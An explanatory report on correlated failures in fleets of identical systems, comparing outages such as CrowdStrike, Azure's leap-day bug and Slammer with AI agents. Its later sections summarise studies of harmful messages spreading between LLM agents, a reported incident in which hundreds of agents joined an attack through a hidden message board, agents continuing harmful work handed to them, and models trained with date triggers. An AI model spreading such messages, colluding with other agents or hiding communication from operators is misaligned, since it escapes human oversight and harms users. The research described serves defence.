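Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but those that had received it kept a copy on disk. When one of these computers restarted, the sensor loaded early, read the file and often crashed Windows again before the computer could download the corrected version. CrowdStrike had made the sensor load early because some malicious software starts before ordinary programs do.

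Somebody therefore had to go to the machine. Microsoft's *KB5042421* gives the manual steps, which include starting Windows in a restricted mode, deleting the faulty file and restarting. Microsoft also released a tool that automated much of this from a separate startup disk or drive, but people might still have to type in a recovery key if the disk was encrypted, according to Microsoft's *KB5042429* (2024).

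If a technician needed 15 minutes to repair each machine, repairing all 8.5 million would take over 2.1 million hours, or about a year of full-time work for 1,000 people. That excludes travel time, which mattered for offices far from the nearest technician.

CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on 22 July, and Meyers testified that most of the recovery came after that. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level by the evening of 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages overstate how complete the repair was, because they include the machines that never crashed. The company still took almost 11 days after withdrawing the file to reach 99%, about 200 times as long as the file had been in circulation.

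The best independent measurements of the CrowdStrike outage's effects come from hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals immediately after the update, based on scans of hospitals' internet services that the researchers were already running to look for cyberattacks. About 58% of the outages they timed in one set of scans ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than two days. The affected services included patient records, medical scans and fetal monitoring. The researchers' scans could not show whether staff found ways to keep working or whether any patient was harmed.

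### Stopping the cause and undoing the damage

The number of faulty machines is a poor guide to the cost of a failure. Knight's fault ran on at most eight servers, while CrowdStrike's ran on about a million times as many. Representative Eric Swalwell said at the hearing that Parametrix, an insurance company, put the losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $5.4 billion. That is about 12 times Knight's loss, but roughly $640 per computer, compared with more than $57 million per server at Knight, though the insurer's estimate may not cover every affected machine.

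The cost per machine differed so much because Knight's servers kept running and could commit the firm's money thousands of times a minute, while the computers with CrowdStrike's file caused harm by being unavailable. AI agents could fail in either way, but Knight is the closer comparison for agents that can make payments or delete records.

A faster response would also have helped the two companies differently. At each incident's average rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited Knight's loss to about $51 million, but CrowdStrike's update would still have left about 545,000 computers down until somebody repaired each one.

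Knight could still lose money after the router stopped, because it held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions whose value could change until it closed them. It could do this from its own trading desks, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to restore machines in offices, airports and hospitals around the world, and the outage cost more the longer this took.

### What CrowdStrike changed

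CrowdStrike fixed the specific fault within weeks. It added a check that the number of fields in a rule type matches the number of values the sensor supplies, and confirmed that no other rule type had the same mismatch. It also stopped the sensor from reading past the end of the list of values.

CrowdStrike now treats rule files much as it treats code. It tests each one internally, sends it to customers who volunteered for early updates, and then releases it more widely if no problem appears. Customers can choose to wait longer or refuse an update. Meyers pointed out that customers who wait lack the latest information about threats, so the delay that protects them from a bad file also leaves them more exposed to new attacks.

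Releasing updates more slowly limits how many machines a bad file can reach, but it doesn't help machines that have already crashed. By July 2025, CrowdStrike had given its sensor the ability to detect that a computer was crashing repeatedly and automatically switch it into safe mode, according to CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO*.

Similar measures had existed for years. Swalwell told the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had released an update in 2007 that also crashed Windows computers. Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually, restoring a working version automatically after an error, and moving code out of the kernel. Meyers argued that protecting Windows without any access to the kernel would be very difficult. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes a meeting earlier in September 2024 where Microsoft, CrowdStrike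 and CrowdStrike's competitors discussed safer ways to release updates.

The absence of another outage is weak evidence that CrowdStrike's changes work. The company says it had released such updates for about a decade before July 2024 without an incident of this kind. If such incidents happened once every ten years on average, there would be about a 90% chance of a year without one even if the changes had achieved nothing. Better evidence would be a count of the faulty files caught in the early stages, or a trial in which CrowdStrike sent a bad file to a group of test machines and measured how many recovered without help.

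## Clock and calendar events that trigger identical systems at the same moment

If a program has a fault that appears only on 29 February, every copy meets the trigger when that day begins, even a copy with no network connection. A backup in another country doesn't help if it runs the same program and its clock is right. CrowdStrike's faulty file, by contrast, had to reach a computer before it could do any harm, so machines that were offline for the 78 minutes of its distribution were unaffected.

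A clock or calendar event can trigger a flaw in every copy of a model at once, before anyone has seen a single failure. People usually know the date years ahead, so an operator who knows about the flaw has plenty of time to fix it. An operator who discovers the flaw only when the copies fail may have no time to intervene.

Many computer systems use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is the same everywhere, so a fault triggered at midnight UTC hits affected systems everywhere at once. A fault triggered by local time gives a little more warning because it moves west with the time zones. Someone who sees it in New York has three hours before California's clocks reach the same point.

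### How dates and times cause failures

Some faults involve times that don't exist or that occur twice. A program may calculate a date such as 29 February 2013, or look for 2:30 a.m. on a morning when the clocks jump from 2:00 to 3:00. Programs can also fail when a clock moves backwards. Meta's *It's time to leave the leap second* (2022) describes code that measures how long a job took by subtracting the start time from the end time. If the clock goes back a second during a very short job, the result is negative, and later steps that use this number may fail.

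Time counters can also overflow, because computers store time as a count of small units in a fixed amount of memory. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds, for example, has 2³² possible values, so it returns to zero after about 49.7 days. If each machine counts from its own startup, the counters normally overflow on different days. But if an operator restarts a whole fleet at once after an update, they all overflow together about seven weeks later.

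Certificates, licences and temporary passwords are designed to stop working at a set time. Failures occur when nobody has renewed them and the software that depends on them cannot handle the expiry.

Shared schedules can cause trouble even when every clock and program works correctly. Thousands of copies that all start a job at 9:00 may overload the service they depend on, even if it could easily handle the same jobs spread over half an hour.

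### The Azure outage of 29 February 2012

Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, run their applications on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical servers. In 2012 Microsoft ran the servers in clusters of about 1,000, each with its own controller program, so that certain errors could not spread between clusters. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* explains why many clusters failed despite this separation.

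Every virtual machine contained a program called the guest agent. When a new virtual machine first started, its agent created a certificate, a digital file that let the server send the agent encrypted secrets. The certificate was meant to last a year, so the agent calculated its end date by adding one to the current year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist. The agent could not create the certificate, so it shut down.

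Virtual machines that were already running had their certificates and mostly kept working. The fault affected only new ones, but Azure's automatic recovery kept creating more of them. On each server, the host agent program waited 25 minutes for a new virtual machine's guest agent to make contact, then restarted the virtual machine. Microsoft had programmed it to treat three such failures in a row as a hardware fault if the virtual machine had not yet run any customer's code. The controller then took the server out of service and recreated its virtual machines on healthy servers. The recreated machines needed new certificates, so they failed again and could put those servers out of service after another 75 minutes.

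A common-mode failure had turned into a cascade. Suppose each server hosts ten virtual machines and the controller moves each one to a different healthy server. One server is out of service after 75 minutes, ten more after 150 minutes, and another hundred after 225 minutes. In a 1,000-server cluster, the rest follow at 300 minutes, although none of the hardware is broken.

Microsoft had prepared for a software fault that spread in this way. Once the number of out-of-service servers in a cluster reached a threshold, the controller stopped all automatic recovery and software updates in that cluster. This circuit breaker worked without anyone knowing the cause, but it also stopped the cluster from moving virtual machines off servers with real hardware faults.

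The times below are in US Pacific time, eight hours behind UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February, 4:00 p.m. | 29 February begins in UTC, and new virtual machines start to fail. |
| 5:15 p.m. | Clusters in the middle of an update reach the threshold. Their controllers halt updates and recovery. |
| 6:38 p.m. | Developers identify the bug. |
| 6:55 p.m. | Microsoft stops customers worldwide from starting, changing or enlarging applications. |
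| 11:20 p.m. | Developers have a corrected guest agent ready to test. |
| 29 February, 2:11 a.m. | The corrected agent works in one production cluster, and Microsoft sends it to the others. |
| 2:47 a.m. | A faulty repair disconnects every virtual machine in seven clusters. |
| 5:23 a.m. | Microsoft announces that customers can manage applications again in most clusters. |
| 8:00 a.m. | The seven clusters are largely working. |

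The date changed on every cluster at once, but the clusters failed at different times. Those in the middle of an update hit the bug immediately, while it spread more slowly through the rest. Alarms from the first clusters gave Microsoft time to protect the others. The company blocked the customer actions that would have created new virtual machines, which it had never before done worldwide.

Microsoft took 158 minutes to find the bug, and the host agents spent the first 75 waiting and retrying. The guest agent failed almost instantly but did not report why. Microsoft concluded that its software should raise an alarm as soon as such an error occurs, and should distinguish software faults from hardware faults before moving anything.

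The repair caused a second outage. Seven clusters had only just begun their update, so engineers returned them to an older host agent with a corrected guest agent. Azure normally installed such changes in stages over many hours, but this time the engineers tested the combination on one server and then installed it on every server in the seven clusters at once. The package contained a networking component that was meant for the newer host agent and did not work with the older one. The test missed this because it had not checked whether the virtual machines could reach the network.

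Virtual machines that had survived the leap-day bug now lost their connections too. Some of them ran a service that other applications used for access control, so the damage reached customers outside the seven clusters. Knight Capital made a similar mistake when its repair spread the fault from one server to eight. In both cases, pressure to act quickly led people to skip the precautions they took with ordinary changes.

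After the outage, Microsoft reviewed its code for date errors and promised better tests for them. A year later, in February 2013, an expired certificate cut off encrypted traffic to Azure's storage service worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Windows Azure Service Disruption from Expired Certificate*. A search for date errors in the code would not have found that problem, because the expiry date was valid and nobody had replaced the certificate in time.

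### The leap second of June 2012

Four months after the Azure outage, a leap second added at the end of 30 June 2012 disrupted websites and airlines. It made the last minute of the day 61 seconds long. Timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds to UTC since 1972 to keep it in step with the Earth's slightly irregular rotation.

Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, has no separate number for a leap second, so it is expected to repeat a second. According to readers in a discussion that Baylink (2012) started on the Linux news site LWN, the fault was that the leap-second code did not send other parts of the operating system the notice they needed that the clock had changed.

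Some programs waiting for their turn to work then woke too early, could not proceed, went back to sleep and immediately woke again. Matthew Palmer, whom bdha (2012) quoted on a mailing list for network operators, saw this loop use up processor time in widely used software such as the MySQL database. Meta reports that Reddit was inaccessible for 30 to 40 minutes. According to TechCentral.ie's *Linux blamed for leap second embarrassment that humbled internet*, Qantas reported two-hour flight delays, and the travel technology company Amadeus blamed the Linux bug for its own disruption.

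These organisations were in different industries and ran different applications, but they shared an operating system. The harm lasted far longer than the trigger because the loops continued after the extra second was over. Setting the clock by hand sent the missing notice, so an administrator could stop the loop by setting the clock to the time it already showed. This was easy to do, but an administrator who didn't already know about the fix had little reason to try it.

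One way to avoid the fault was to adjust clocks gradually instead of making them jump. Readers on LWN mentioned that Google had chosen this approach, so its machines never encountered a repeated second. At a conference in October 2026, the world's timekeepers voted to end leap seconds in practice. From 20 May 2027, UTC may differ from time based on the Earth's rotation by up to an hour instead of 0.9 seconds, according to Dickinson (2026), in *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'*.

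Euronews' *World time to drop the leap second from May 2027* (2026) reports that timekeepers cited risks to computers and the prospect of the first negative leap second. They had always been able to remove a second as well as add one, but had never needed to. Programmers had therefore been able to observe the effects of 27 added seconds on their systems, but never of a removed one.

### The Ericsson certificate of December 2018

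At 4:30 a.m. UK time on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to mobile networks to handle customers' data connections. All 25 million direct customers of the British operator O2 lost service at times over almost 23 hours, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), an investigation report by the UK communications regulator, Ofcom.

In Japan, SoftBank (2018) detected the malfunction at 1:39 p.m. local time, nine minutes after the expiry, in all of its Ericsson packet switches, the machines that direct mobile data. It had installed them in both Tokyo and Osaka, but the second centre gave no protection because its machines ran the same software. Ericsson told SoftBank that operators in 11 countries had failed at the same time. Independent measurements partly support this. OpenSignal's *Multiple operators across the globe hit simultaneously by Ericsson network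 outage* (2018) examined data from hundreds of networks and found sudden, significant losses of 4G service at three, in Vietnam, Japan and the UK.

The software had been in operation for nine months. A staged rollout could have exposed the fault only if the last stage came after the certificate's expiry date. Copies that operators installed in different weeks could still fail in the same minute, because they all contained the same certificate. Giving copies different expiry dates would have turned one large outage into several small ones, and the first would have been a warning.

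O2 assembled its incident team within 20 minutes, then took about 12 hours to find a working fix. It restored service gradually to avoid overloading the network as phones reconnected. SoftBank recovered by reverting all its switches to an older software version. According to Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), the fault was in two versions of the software, so an operator with some machines on an unaffected version would probably have kept part of its network running.

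O2's tests of new software had not revealed the problem. Ofcom found that nobody had told O2 about the certificate, which Ericsson had built into the software, and that further checks by O2 would not have been feasible. It cleared O2 of breaking its obligations. Ericsson was in a better position to prevent the outage, since a supplier can list every certificate in its own product and when each one expires. Ofcom now expects operators to ask their suppliers for specific assurances about this.

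### Claude's desktop app and the missing hour

On Sunday 8 March 2026, clocks in most of the United States skipped from 2:00 a.m. to 3:00 a.m. for daylight saving time. Anthropic's Claude desktop app then stopped responding for some users who had scheduled tasks in Cowork, its tool for general office work, or Claude Code, its tool for programming.

Anthropic's *Claude Desktop app unresponsive* (2026) attributes the failure to an infinite loop, which the app entered when it could not match tasks scheduled during the skipped hour to a real time. Anthropic has not published the code, but such a loop is easy to write by accident. Suppose a program searches for the next time the clock will read 2:30. It calls a standard date function for 2:30 on 8 March, and the function returns 3:30 because 2:30 does not exist that day. The result does not match, so the program repeats the call and gets 3:30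 every time.

The failure was in the scheduler, which was part of the harness rather than the model, so any other model in the same app would have been just as unreachable. A model can also have its own date trigger. In experiments, researchers have trained models to behave differently depending on the year stated in their input.

Anthropic posted its first public notice at 17:57 UTC, almost 11 hours after the clocks changed in New York and almost eight hours after they changed in Los Angeles. By then it had disabled scheduled tasks in the desktop versions of both products. It announced at 18:27 that it had identified the problem and was preparing a fix. At 19:42, one hour and 45 minutes after the first notice, it told users to install the fix, version 1.1.5749. The delay before the notice was longer, perhaps partly because fewer people use such tools on a Sunday morning.

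Users unable to update immediately could set their computers to a time zone without daylight saving time. This removed the trigger but not the bug, much as resetting the clock did in 2012. Anthropic was also working on a server-side fix that could help users who did not install the update. The company did not say how many users the fault affected.

European clocks did not change until 29 March, which limited the fault's reach by giving users there three weeks to install the corrected version. An app that freezes also does less harm than one that acts when it should not. When the clocks go back in autumn, an hour occurs twice, so a badly written scheduler could run a task twice. This would be a nuisance with an agent that summarises email, but an agent that pays invoices might pay them all again.

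### How jitter spreads out scheduled work

People tend to schedule tasks at round times, and the documentation they copy from uses round times in its examples. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, a guide for developers who build agents on that company's network, includes examples of a job that runs every hour on the hour and a daily report at 8:00. Agents with such schedules all contact their model provider at the same moment, even if they belong to unrelated customers.

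Suppose a million agents start at 9:00 and each sends one request within the first second. The provider has spare capacity for 5,000 requests a second, so it needs 200 seconds to answer them all. If each agent gives up after 30 seconds, the provider answers 150,000 requests in time and the other 850,000 fail. Many of the agents whose requests failed will probably try again and add to the load.

Jitter, a random delay added to each agent's start, removes the peak. N agents spread evenly over W seconds send N/W requests a second, so the provider can keep up on average if W is greater than N divided by its spare capacity, which here is 200 seconds. With delays of up to ten minutes, about 1,667 requests arrive each second, a third of what the provider can handle. That number varies little from second to second, with a standard deviation of about 41 requests.

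Anthropic uses jitter in Claude Code because many sessions would otherwise contact its servers at the same moment, according to *Scheduled tasks*, part of the Claude Code manual. Most repeating tasks start late by up to half the time between runs, to a maximum of 30 minutes. One-off tasks set for the hour or half hour start up to 90 seconds early. A 90-second spread would not be enough in the example above, because the servers would still receive more than 11,000 requests a second. It may be enough in practice if far fewer people schedule one-off tasks.

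Claude Code makes an exception for tasks that run every five minutes and does not delay them. Anthropic temporarily stores recently processed text so that the model can reuse it, and this storage can expire after five minutes. A run exactly five minutes after the previous one would miss it, so Claude Code starts each run 15 seconds sooner. This avoids processing the text again, but the most frequent tasks can still coincide.

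The desktop app delays each scheduled task by up to ten minutes, and the delay stays the same for that task, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Code Desktop*. A fixed delay spreads the load just as well as a new random delay each day, and it lets users know when to expect their results. The app also limits the rush of missed tasks after an interruption. If a computer has been asleep for six days, a daily task runs once when the computer wakes, instead of six times.

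Temporary storage can synchronize copies of a model. Pan (2026), in *The Cache Stampede That Hit Your Model Provider Instead of Your Database*, describes a fleet in which every agent begins with the same long instructions. By Pan's figures, saving those instructions in the provider's storage costs 12.5 times as much as reusing them. If the saved instructions expire and a thousand agents call at once, each call may be charged the higher price because no new saved version is ready to reuse. Nothing fails in this scenario, and the owner discovers the problem on the bill. Pan offers it as an illustration, without measurements, and recommends that agents refreshing the storage on a timer randomly shift each refresh by up to 30 seconds either way.

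Real data on peaks in AI services are scarce, and the closest evidence comes from ordinary cloud computing. *Serverless Cold Starts and Where to Find Them* (2024) analysed small cloud programs that run only when something triggers them. Timers made up 42% of the triggers but contributed little to the daily rise and fall in load, which came mainly from people's activity. Many of the timed programs ran rarely and needed very little computing power.

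That finding is a reason not to assume that timers dominate the load on AI services. But it does not rule out short peaks, because the study's breakdown by type of trigger used hourly averages. In the example above, the million requests at 9:00 would add only about 278 a second to that hour's average. Anthropic's use of jitter suggests that it expects such peaks, but it has not published their size.

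Jitter also gives operators time to stop a faulty scheduled task before every agent runs it. If agents start at random times over 30 minutes and someone stops the schedule after five, only about a sixth of them have run. Jitter would not have helped with Ericsson's certificate, which expired at the same moment for every copy, active or idle.

### The 2038 limit and tests with future dates

The best-known future date is 19 January 2038. Many older programs store time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a 32-bit counter that allows negative numbers. The counter reaches its largest possible value, 2³¹ − 1 (2,147,483,647), at 03:14:07 UTC on that day. One second later, a typical counter jumps to its most negative value, and the program reads the date as 13 December 1901.

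A 64-bit counter solves the problem for billions of years, and most modern computers use one. The risk remains in old equipment, stored files and programs that still pass the time along in 32 bits. Some of these can fail well before 2038 because they calculate future dates. For example, a program that calculates the end date of a 12-year loan taken out in December 2026 needs a date beyond the 32-bit limit.

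Engineers can look for such faults by setting a test machine's clock forward or by using software that gives a single program a false date. These tests are unusually informative for a fleet of identical copies, because one copy with its date set to 29 February can show what would happen to all of them.

The test has to include the right actions as well as the right date. An Azure virtual machine already running on 28 February 2012 could have passed midnight without trouble, because the bug appeared only when a new machine started. Moving the clock to the end of June would not have been enough to test the leap second. Linux adds the extra second only after its clock-synchronisation software announces it, so the tester would have had to imitate that announcement too.

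Agents are harder to test by moving the clock forward because they rely on many outside services. If a tester sets an agent's clock to 2038 but the websites it visits still use the current date, their certificates will appear to have expired and the agent will fail for a reason unrelated to 2038. The tester has to build copies of those services with matching clocks, or accept that the test covers only the agent's own software.

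## The Slammer worm and harmful messages that spread between AI agents

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and every machine it takes over becomes a new source. It needs contact to spread, unlike a failure triggered by a clock, which can affect many copies together without any contact between them. Slammer, also called Sapphire, was the fastest worm of its time and began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003.

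The vulnerable machines shared a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. One short message was enough to take over a machine, which then sent the same message to random internet addresses. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. The worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and considered this a minimum.

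Slammer's traffic overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures, although the worm was not written to destroy anything. Microsoft had released a fix months earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

### The logistic equation

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, had already used a simple equation to describe an earlier worm, Code Red:

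da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, t is time, and da/dt is the speed at which the share grows. K is the number of machines that each infected machine infects per unit of time at the start, when almost all the others are still uninfected. The factor (1 − a) is the share still uninfected. It slows the growth because more and more of the worm's messages reach machines it already has. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

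a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

T is the moment when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Long before T, the infected share doubles every (ln 2)/K units of time. The equation assumes that infected machines all work at the same speed, choose targets at random and never recover.

Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives K = (ln 2)/8.5, or about 0.08 per second. Infected machines at first sent an average of about 4,000 messages a second each, and roughly 75,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses were vulnerable. Each machine should therefore have found 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion, or about 0.07, new victims a second, which is close to the estimate from the doubling time.

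The same calculation shows that fixing some machines also protects the rest for longer, because halving the number of vulnerable machines halves K. Code Red's K was about 1.8 per hour in July 2001 but only 0.7 when the worm became active again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little less than 40% of its July level.

### From one machine to a million

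Twenty doublings turn one infected machine into 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. At 8.5 seconds each, this takes 170 seconds. After two minutes the worm has infected only about 18,000 machines, less than 2% of the million, so an operator who notices it then has 50 seconds before it reaches the rest. Reaching a billion machines would take only ten more doublings, or another 85 seconds.

The real worm could not keep spreading at its initial rate. The logistic equation predicts that Slammer would infect 90% of 75,000 vulnerable machines in about two minutes and 45 seconds, starting from one. The measurements show only that this took less than ten minutes, but they also show that growth slowed after about three. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that each infected machine sent messages as fast as its connection allowed, so machines that shared a connection competed for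 it. Total traffic peaked at about 55 million messages a second. It would have reached 300 million if all 75,000 machines had kept sending 4,000 a second.

Many sites began blocking the worm's messages within an hour. This eased network congestion but protected almost no machines, because Slammer had already infected nearly every vulnerable one.

Identical copies can also slow a worm's spread. In the first version of Code Red, a programming error made every copy try the same lists of addresses in the same order. New copies mostly repeated the work of old ones, so the worm spread slowly and never infected many machines.

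### Experiments with language-model agents

Agents can also pass harmful content to one another. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated agents running on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can process images. They gave some of the agents an altered image that made an agent produce harmful text. In each round, they paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair asked the other about an image from its own memory. Only the agent that asked could pass the image on.

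In the largest run, which had a million agents, the image reached almost all of them in fewer than 32 rounds. The researchers started this run with the image already in 1,024 agents to reduce the computation needed. Starting from one agent would have taken about 17 more rounds even if every contact had passed the image on, because the number of affected agents can grow by only about half in each early round.

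Three studies tested newer models in more realistic settings. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent running on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source program for personal AI agents, would store a harmful message, act on it and pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied harmless and harmful ideas in small teams of agents and in chains of brief meetings. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the agents were connected only by files that their users shared.

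| Experiment | Agents | Contact | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 256, one affected at the start | Random pairs | 24 rounds | About 98% or more affected |
| Gu and colleagues | 1 million, 1,024 affected at the start | Random pairs | Under 32 rounds | Almost all affected |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,250 separate trials | An affected agent contacts a new one | Up to three attempts | 63% success, from 40% to 84% by model |
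| Zhang and colleagues | 90 chains | Each agent contacts the next | Up to five hops | Average of 3.0 to 4.8 hops, depending on how the message travelled |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Teams of six, one affected at the start | Direct messages | 30 turns | Three of six models resisted a message about AI supremacy |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | 30, with three starting files | Shared files | Up to 60 steps | 60–100% affected |

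The simulations measure time in rounds or steps, so none of these results gives a doubling time to compare with Slammer's. Thirty rounds would take half an hour if agents met once a minute, or a month if they met once a day. Zhang and colleagues also published curves for 40,000 agents, which they calculated from their trials rather than measured.

Evidence from real networks is more reassuring so far. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to start self-spreading messages but no sign that any had spread very successfully. In their own imitation of Moltbook, they could not create a message that kept spreading through posts alone. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the harmful ones.

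The Hugging Face attack is less reassuring. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 found the secret message board and about 700 joined the attack. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists an unnoticed communication channel, shared inputs and independent discovery as possible explanations for why so many found the same board.

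Wu and colleagues also tested why agents might join in. On normal tasks, agents took a prohibited action in 0–5% of cases. When given a record of harmful work already under way, they continued it in 40–95% of cases, 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when asked directly for the same harmful action. An operator who tests agents only on ordinary tasks could therefore badly underestimate how far a harmful plan might spread. However, the experiment covered a single handover and did not show a plan spreading by itself through a group.

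### How agents differ from database servers

Slammer's message had the same effect on every vulnerable server, but agents interpret what they read and may refuse, forget or change it. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, a message about American dominance gradually turned into one about the importance of the agents' computer systems. Ideas that changed like this often kept spreading just as well, so rewording can weaken the harm without stopping the spread. But in some of Zhang and colleagues' chains, rewording made the message less persuasive and the chains shorter.

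Agents also have fewer contacts. Slammer could send its message to any internet address, whereas the agents in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had to wait until a user asked them to read an affected file. The number of affected agents grew by about one every two steps instead of doubling. More than half of the affected agents did not pass the message on, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions.

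Such an outbreak can be hard to end even if it grows slowly. In one run, a single file kept affecting new readers for 41 steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 infections. Resetting an agent's memory doesn't help for long if the agent later reads that file again. Agents can also be connected in ways nobody planned. Wu and colleagues found that one testing tool's default settings allowed data to pass between agents' supposedly separate workspaces.

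A company that serves a model to many users can update a filter or an instruction for all of them at once, a defence that the owners of SQL Server machines lacked. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, a short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped almost all transmission, and some warned agents persuaded affected ones to remove the message. But the company first has to notice the problem, and a hasty update to every copy carries the same risk as CrowdStrike's did. People who run open models on their own computers have no central operator to protect them.

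The closest parallel with Slammer is that copies of a model share the same vulnerability. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the message essentially every time they read an affected file, and those running GPT-5.6 Luna did so 69% of the time. Finding a message that spread among Luna agents took 4,002 development runs. That is a real obstacle, but an attacker has to overcome it only once, and the message can then work on any number of copies.

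### When the spread dies out

An outbreak dies out if its branching ratio, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number, R, is below one. In *Agent Smith*, the share c of agents that carry the image follows this equation:

dc/dt = β·c·(1 − c)/2 − γ·c

β is the probability that an affected agent passes the image on when it asks the question, and γ is the probability that an affected agent recovers in a given round. The division by two is there because an agent asks in only half of its conversations. The first term is the logistic equation with K = β/2, and the second subtracts the agents that recover.

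While most agents are still unaffected, each affected agent affects β/2 others per round and stays affected for 1/γ rounds on average, so R = β/(2γ). The spread dies out if β is no greater than 2γ. Otherwise the affected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, R is 4 and 75% of the agents end up affected. Raising γ to 0.4 lowers R to 1, and the image eventually disappears. Slammer's equation has no recovery term, so in that model the worm spreads until it has infected every vulnerable machine.

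Recovery has to be fast when agents have many contacts. Zhang and colleagues assume in their projection that every agent meets five others per cycle. With the most resistant model, which accepted the message 40% of the time, each affected agent adds two more, so one becomes three. Operators would have to clean more than two thirds of the affected agents in every cycle to stop the spread. Cleaning half would still leave about 37% of the population affected. Reducing the number of contacts also lowers R, and a later section discusses this safeguard.

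Using several models can also bring R below one. In the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where all agents in a run used the same model, each agent affected early on passed the message to between 1.3 and 2.1 others. Suppose a message works on only one model and agents meet at random. If R is 2.1 when all agents use that model, it falls below one when fewer than about 48% of them do.

This protection disappears if the same message works on several models. Gu and colleagues tested a population of agents in which half ran LLaVA and half ran InstructBLIP, another image model. They used an image designed to affect both models, and by the end it had reached almost all the agents of each kind.

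## Cloud and AI service outages: shared dependencies and coincidence

In October 2025, a fault in one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped services that had little in common except where they ran. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) lists Prime video streaming, Amazon Music and the messaging app Signal among them. AI models also depend on cloud services, so copies can all stop at once even if the model itself has no flaw.

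### How DynamoDB lost its address

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Those machines change often, so AWS automated the updates. A program, the DNS Planner, writes plans that list which machines to use, and three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS ran the copies in separate groups of data centres so that updates would continue if one failed.

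Late on 19 October, two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. The second Enactor applied one of these and began deleting old plans.
4. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
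5. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, and every address in the record went with it.

The deletion emptied the record and prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

Running three Enactors instead of one protected AWS against a crash but made this race possible, because each Enactor checked a plan's age only once, at the start. A second check just before each change would have made the overwrite much less likely.

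### Why recovery took 12 more hours

The fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the record at 2:25 a.m., but according to AWS, the disruption lasted until 2:20 that afternoon.

Most of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. Its management software holds a lease, a temporary claim, on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. During the fault, the leases gradually expired. Existing virtual machines kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

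When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew the leases on a huge number of servers. The renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were renewed by 5:28 a.m.

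The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new virtual machines. Some machines started without working connections, so automatic health checks failed even when the equipment was sound. The failed checks took healthy capacity out of service until engineers switched off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

Two smaller failures exposed dependencies that customers could hardly have known about. Some users around the world could not log in to Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, because a defect made it use a login service in Virginia. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but an account-data system sent it invalid responses that locked customers out. AWS had designed the centre to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but not if its responses were invalid.

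AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which divides traffic among servers, can remove after failed health checks. It also planned to test the lease-recovery process and limit incoming work based on queue length.

### How retries turn a short failure into a long overload

Engineers call a failure metastable if it continues after its trigger has gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) uses the retry storm as its standard example. A program that receives no answer in time usually sends its request again. If a server is slow because it is overloaded, these retries add to its load.

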